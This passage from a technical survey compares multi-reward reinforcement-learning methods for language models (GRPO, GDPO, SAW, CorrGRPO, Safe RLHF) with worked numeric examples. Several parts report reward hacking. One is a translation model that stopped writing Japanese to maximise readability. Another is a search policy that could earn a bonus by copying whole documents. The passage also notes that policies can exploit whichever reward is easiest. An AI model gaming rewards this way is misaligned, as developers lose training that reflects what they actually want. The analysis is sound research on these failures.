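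Changing the weights did little to protect correctness. With the 7-billion-parameter model, cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how many responses exceeded the length limit, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. Giving the length reward only to short responses with correct answers worked better. With this change, GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose to 57.7%, above the original model's, with 12.3% of responses over the limit. GRPO with the same reward reached 53.3%, with 29.2% over the limit.

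With two rewards, GDPO's test pass rates were 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points higher than GRPO's on four programming benchmarks. With a third reward for code that runs without errors, the pass rates were nearly equal, but GDPO's programs had fewer errors and fewer of its responses were too long.

### Scale, variance and the meaning of the weights

Standardising each reward separately also prevents a reward with a large spread from dominating the total. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) proposed this step for that reason in *MO-GRPO*, four months before GDPO appeared. They prove that when the rewards are uncorrelated and the group is large, each reward's correlation with the GRPO advantage equals its standard deviation divided by the total's. If two such rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the total's is 5.1, so the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. The policy then learns almost entirely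 from the second reward, even if the first matters just as much. Standardising the two rewards separately makes both correlations 0.71.

This went badly in their translation experiment, which used GRPO to train a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to translate English into easily readable Japanese. One reward measured accuracy and the other measured readability, which varied more. The model learned to stop writing Japanese. One of its outputs was a simplified English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability. GPT-4o mini preferred this model's output to the untrained model's only 35.6% of the time, compared with 68.8% when the rewards were standardised separately.

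Girgis and colleagues express the problem in terms of weights. If $Z_k$ is reward $k$ after standardisation and $\sigma_k$ its standard deviation in the group, GRPO's advantage for the weighted total is

$$A=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{\sigma_k}{\sigma_{\text{total}}}\,Z_k$$

The effective weight is therefore the chosen weight multiplied by the reward's spread. GDPO removes the spread factor, but this changes what the weights mean. Weights in a weighted sum set how many points of safety are worth one point of helpfulness, whereas GDPO's weights compare standard deviations, which differ between prompts and change as the policy learns.

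In the sleeping-tablet example, the response that gives the dose leads by two points on helpfulness, and the referral to a pharmacist leads by three on safety. At a helpfulness weight of 0.55, their weighted totals are 2.10 and 2.35, so GRPO favours the referral. GDPO turns both leads into the same standardised difference, so it favours the dose, because helpfulness has the larger weight. The two responses tie at a helpfulness weight of 0.6 under GRPO and 0.5 under GDPO. Standardising removes the scores' original units, which a developer may want to keep if they are meaningful.

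Separate standardisation also gives more credit for rare successes. Suppose two of four responses meet only the first criterion, one meets only the second, and one meets neither. GRPO gives the three that meet a criterion the same advantage, 0.5. GDPO gives 0.37 to each of the two that meet the common criterion and 0.63 to the one that meets the rare criterion. *BalCapRL* (2026), a study of image captioning, proves that equal weighted totals need not give equal advantages under separate standardisation, and presents this as useful information that GRPO discards. The difference is useful if the rare criterion is harder and the policy needs more practice at it, but it is a distortion if the developer values the two criteria equally.

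### Stage-aware weighting

Dividing by a small standard deviation can also magnify noise. In *SAW*, He, Bi and colleagues (2026) point out that models learn some rewards much sooner than others. Once nearly every response scores well on one reward, the remaining differences may be meaningless, but GDPO scales them to the same size as differences on a reward the model is still learning.

Suppose four responses score 0.90, 1.00, 0.95 and 0.95 on a nearly mastered reward, and 0.4, 0, 0 and 0 on a second reward. Only the first response has made real progress, but GDPO gives it an advantage of 0.28 before batch rescaling, compared with 0.72 for the second response. GRPO ranks them correctly here, but it can make the same mistake when the progress is as small as the noise.

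He and colleagues' remedy, published in June 2026, is stage-aware dynamic weighting (SAW). It weights each of the $n$ rewards by its coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, calculated over the batch:

$$w_k=n\,\frac{\mathrm{CV}_k}{\sum_l \mathrm{CV}_l},\qquad \mathrm{CV}_k=\frac{\sigma_k}{\mu_k}$$

The factor $n$ is used with GDPO. SAW can also weight the raw rewards before GRPO adds them. If the whole batch looked like these four responses, the coefficients would be 0.04 and 2, and the weights would be 0.04 and 1.96. The first response's advantage would rise to 2.9, and the second's would fall to −0.9. The calculation adds almost no computation to training.

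SAW's weighting is based on the assumption that a model has little left to learn from a reward once most responses score well on it. This is risky for safety. If a model passes a safety check 99% of the time and a correctness check half the time, the coefficients are 0.1 and 1, so safety gets a tenth as much weight as correctness. The 1% of responses that fail the safety check may be the ones that matter most. Developers can multiply SAW's weights by fixed priorities, but they would have to anticipate the problem.

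The gains in tool calling were small. Adding SAW to GDPO raised accuracy from 33.8% to 34.0% with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 35.6% to 36.6% with a 3-billion-parameter model. Adding it to GRPO raised accuracy by 1.0 and 0.1 points, respectively. These figures are averages over four evaluation runs, so they may not reflect variation between training runs.

### Other researchers' tests of GDPO

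He and colleagues' experiments also compare GDPO with GRPO directly, as do two studies on other tasks. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, trained programming models with seven rewards, from valid syntax to running speed. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging*, trained models to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, with small bonuses for sending several queries at once and for extracting the right information from the results. The table shows average accuracy:

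| Test | Model | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, tool calling | 1.5B | 32.6% | 33.8% |
| | 3B | 36.3% | 35.6% |
| Hu and colleagues, programming | 0.5B | 26.0% | 26.0% |
| | 1.5B | 35.6% | 35.4% |
| | 3B | 43.3% | 43.4% |
| | 7B | 47.3% | 48.9% |
| Liu, Mao and colleagues, search | 3B Base | 40.3% | 42.2% |
| | 3B Instruct | 38.4% | 41.6% |
| | 7B Base | 40.3% | 44.5% |
| | 7B Instruct | 40.0% | 42.2% |

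GDPO was clearly better only in the search experiments, where each bonus was worth 0.1 and the reward for the answer went up to 1. Separate standardisation makes the bonuses count for much more, which could explain the gain. A GRPO run with larger bonuses would show whether GDPO adds anything beyond the extra weight. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (Chen, van Krieken and colleagues, 2026) also reports an advantage for GDPO, of about 2% on average in answering questions about images.

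Hu and colleagues were testing their own method, CorrGRPO, which had the highest average at every size, including 51.5% at 7 billion parameters. CorrGRPO keeps the weighted total, as GRPO does, but divides it by the square root of the sum of all the correlations between rewards, including each reward's correlation with itself. In the example with two responses, it gives the better one an advantage of 0.5 whether that response meets one criterion or both, so it has the same collapse that GDPO was designed to remove. If CorrGRPO really is the better method for this task, this collapse cannot be the main limit on GRPO's performance.

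*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training runs, is more negative. It describes four failed attempts at separate standardisation and concludes that auxiliary rewards diluted the signal from correctness. It recommends giving auxiliary rewards only when the answer is correct, much as Liu and colleagues did with length. The evidence is weak because it comes from informal logs, and because one of the four runs crashed or became unstable and another ran out of memory.

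Another objection applies to any method that sums rewards. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues that GDPO still weights rewards implicitly, so conflicting preferences can interfere with one another. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains agents to support caregivers, describes the most serious case, in which a response can violate a safety rule and still receive a positive advantage if it scores well enough on everything else.

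### A limit instead of a weight

A developer who wants to avoid that trade can maximise helpfulness subject to a limit on harm. Dai and others used this approach in Safe RLHF (2024), with one learned model for the reward and another for the cost of harm. If $r$ is the reward, $c$ the cost and $d$ the limit, the objective, leaving out the KL penalty, is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)]\le d$$

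The usual way to solve such a problem is to subtract a penalty whose strength changes during training:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)]-d\big),\qquad \lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta(\mathbb{E}[c]-d)\big)$$

The policy learns from the weighted sum $r-\lambda c$. Training adjusts the multiplier $\lambda$, raising it while the average cost is above the limit and lowering it while the average cost is below. Suppose the cost is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise, the limit is 5%, and the step size $\eta$ is 10. If 9% of responses are harmful, the next update adds 0.4 to $\lambda$. If the rate then drops to 3%, an update subtracts 0.2.

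Dai and others trained Alpaca in three rounds and reported that human evaluators found it more helpful and less harmful afterwards. As with Agnihotri's thresholds, the limit applies only to the average.

Combining this approach with GRPO is difficult because standardising the rewards can cancel the effect of the penalty multiplier. In Han's set-up, a scorer estimates the probability $p$ that a response helps with a harmful request. The basic reward is $1-p$, and a penalty with multiplier $\lambda$ makes it $1-(1+\lambda)p$. If two responses have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6, their rewards are 0.8 and 0.4 when $\lambda=0$, and 0.2 and −1.4 when $\lambda=3$. Standardising either pair gives 0.71 and −0.71, so the multiplier has no effect on these prompts. In Han's runs, the multiplier rose to between 3.2 and 4.7 without reducing harm.

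Girgis and colleagues had already proposed standardising the reward and each cost separately before applying the multipliers, the same order as in GDPO. They reported more stable training and better compliance with the limits in a grid game, simulated driving and mathematics. Han also tried leaving the advantages unscaled.

Limits also require the scorer to get the average rate right, which ranking does not. Han used a 4-billion-parameter model as the scorer and set limits of 10% on both harmful help and refusals of innocent requests. The scorer overstated the refusal rate by 16 percentage points, so meeting the limit would have required a true rate of −6%, which is impossible. The penalty on refusing therefore kept rising, even though the model being trained refused only about 2% of innocent requests, and it worked against the penalty on harm. Han corrected the scores with a few hundred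 labelled responses, but used the corrected scores only for the penalties and limits.

Han tested these changes on a vision-language model with 2 billion parameters, using 1,037 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. Harmful responses fell from 8.9% with ordinary GRPO to 7.6% with separate standardisation and uncorrected scores, and to 4.8% with corrected scores. The last figure is an average over three runs, each of which had a lower rate than its GRPO counterpart. Refusals on 100 held-out innocent requests rose from 1.3% to 4.0%. The strictest limit also did not hold on new prompts. In runs with limits of 20%, 10% and 5%, the harm rates on the test prompts were 12.0%, 7.6% and 6.5%.

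### What explicit rewards offer over pairs

Explicit rewards are most useful where nobody has preference pairs or even example answers. In *Decomposer*, Kim, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) trained models to turn a list of musical notes into a short program that plays them. They found only 688 substantial human-written programs in the language they used. After SFT on synthetic examples, they ran reinforcement learning with two rewards. The first measured how closely the notes each program produced matched the original, and the second came from a language model that checked the code against 12 readability criteria. On real music, the 8-billion-parameter model's score for matching the start of each note rose from 0.10 to 0.60 out of 1, and its readability score rose from 0.54 to 0.61. DPO could have used the same scores to label pairs, but it would have lost the information about how much the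 scores in each pair differed.

Kim and colleagues could also change the balance between accuracy and readability without relabelling anything. With no weight on readability, the programs reproduced the music more accurately but often listed the notes one by one. Raising the weight made the code easier to edit but less faithful to the music. Each setting still required its own training run, as in MODPO.

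A developer can also plot each reward during training. In the search experiments, the bonus for multiple queries rose quickly under GRPO while the reward for correct answers lagged behind. A single DPO margin would not have shown this difference. But a curve that looks good can still be misleading. In Liu and colleagues' mathematics experiment, GRPO's average length reward stayed almost perfect while its longest responses were getting longer.

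Sampling is the main burden, because every step of GRPO needs a new group of responses for each prompt, and a person or program has to score them all. Checking a sum is easy, but Kim and colleagues needed a language model to judge readability. Zhou and colleagues' reinforcement-learning runs also took much longer than MODPO.

Each additional score also gives the policy something else to exploit. Over-optimisation occurs with direct methods too, but with several rewards the policy can concentrate on whichever is easiest to satisfy. In the search experiments, the policy earned the bonus for extracting information if the right answer appeared anywhere in the extracted text, so it could have earned the bonus by copying every document in full. The extracts contained less irrelevant material than the documents, but Liu, Mao and colleagues had to measure this separately because it didn't affect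 the reward.
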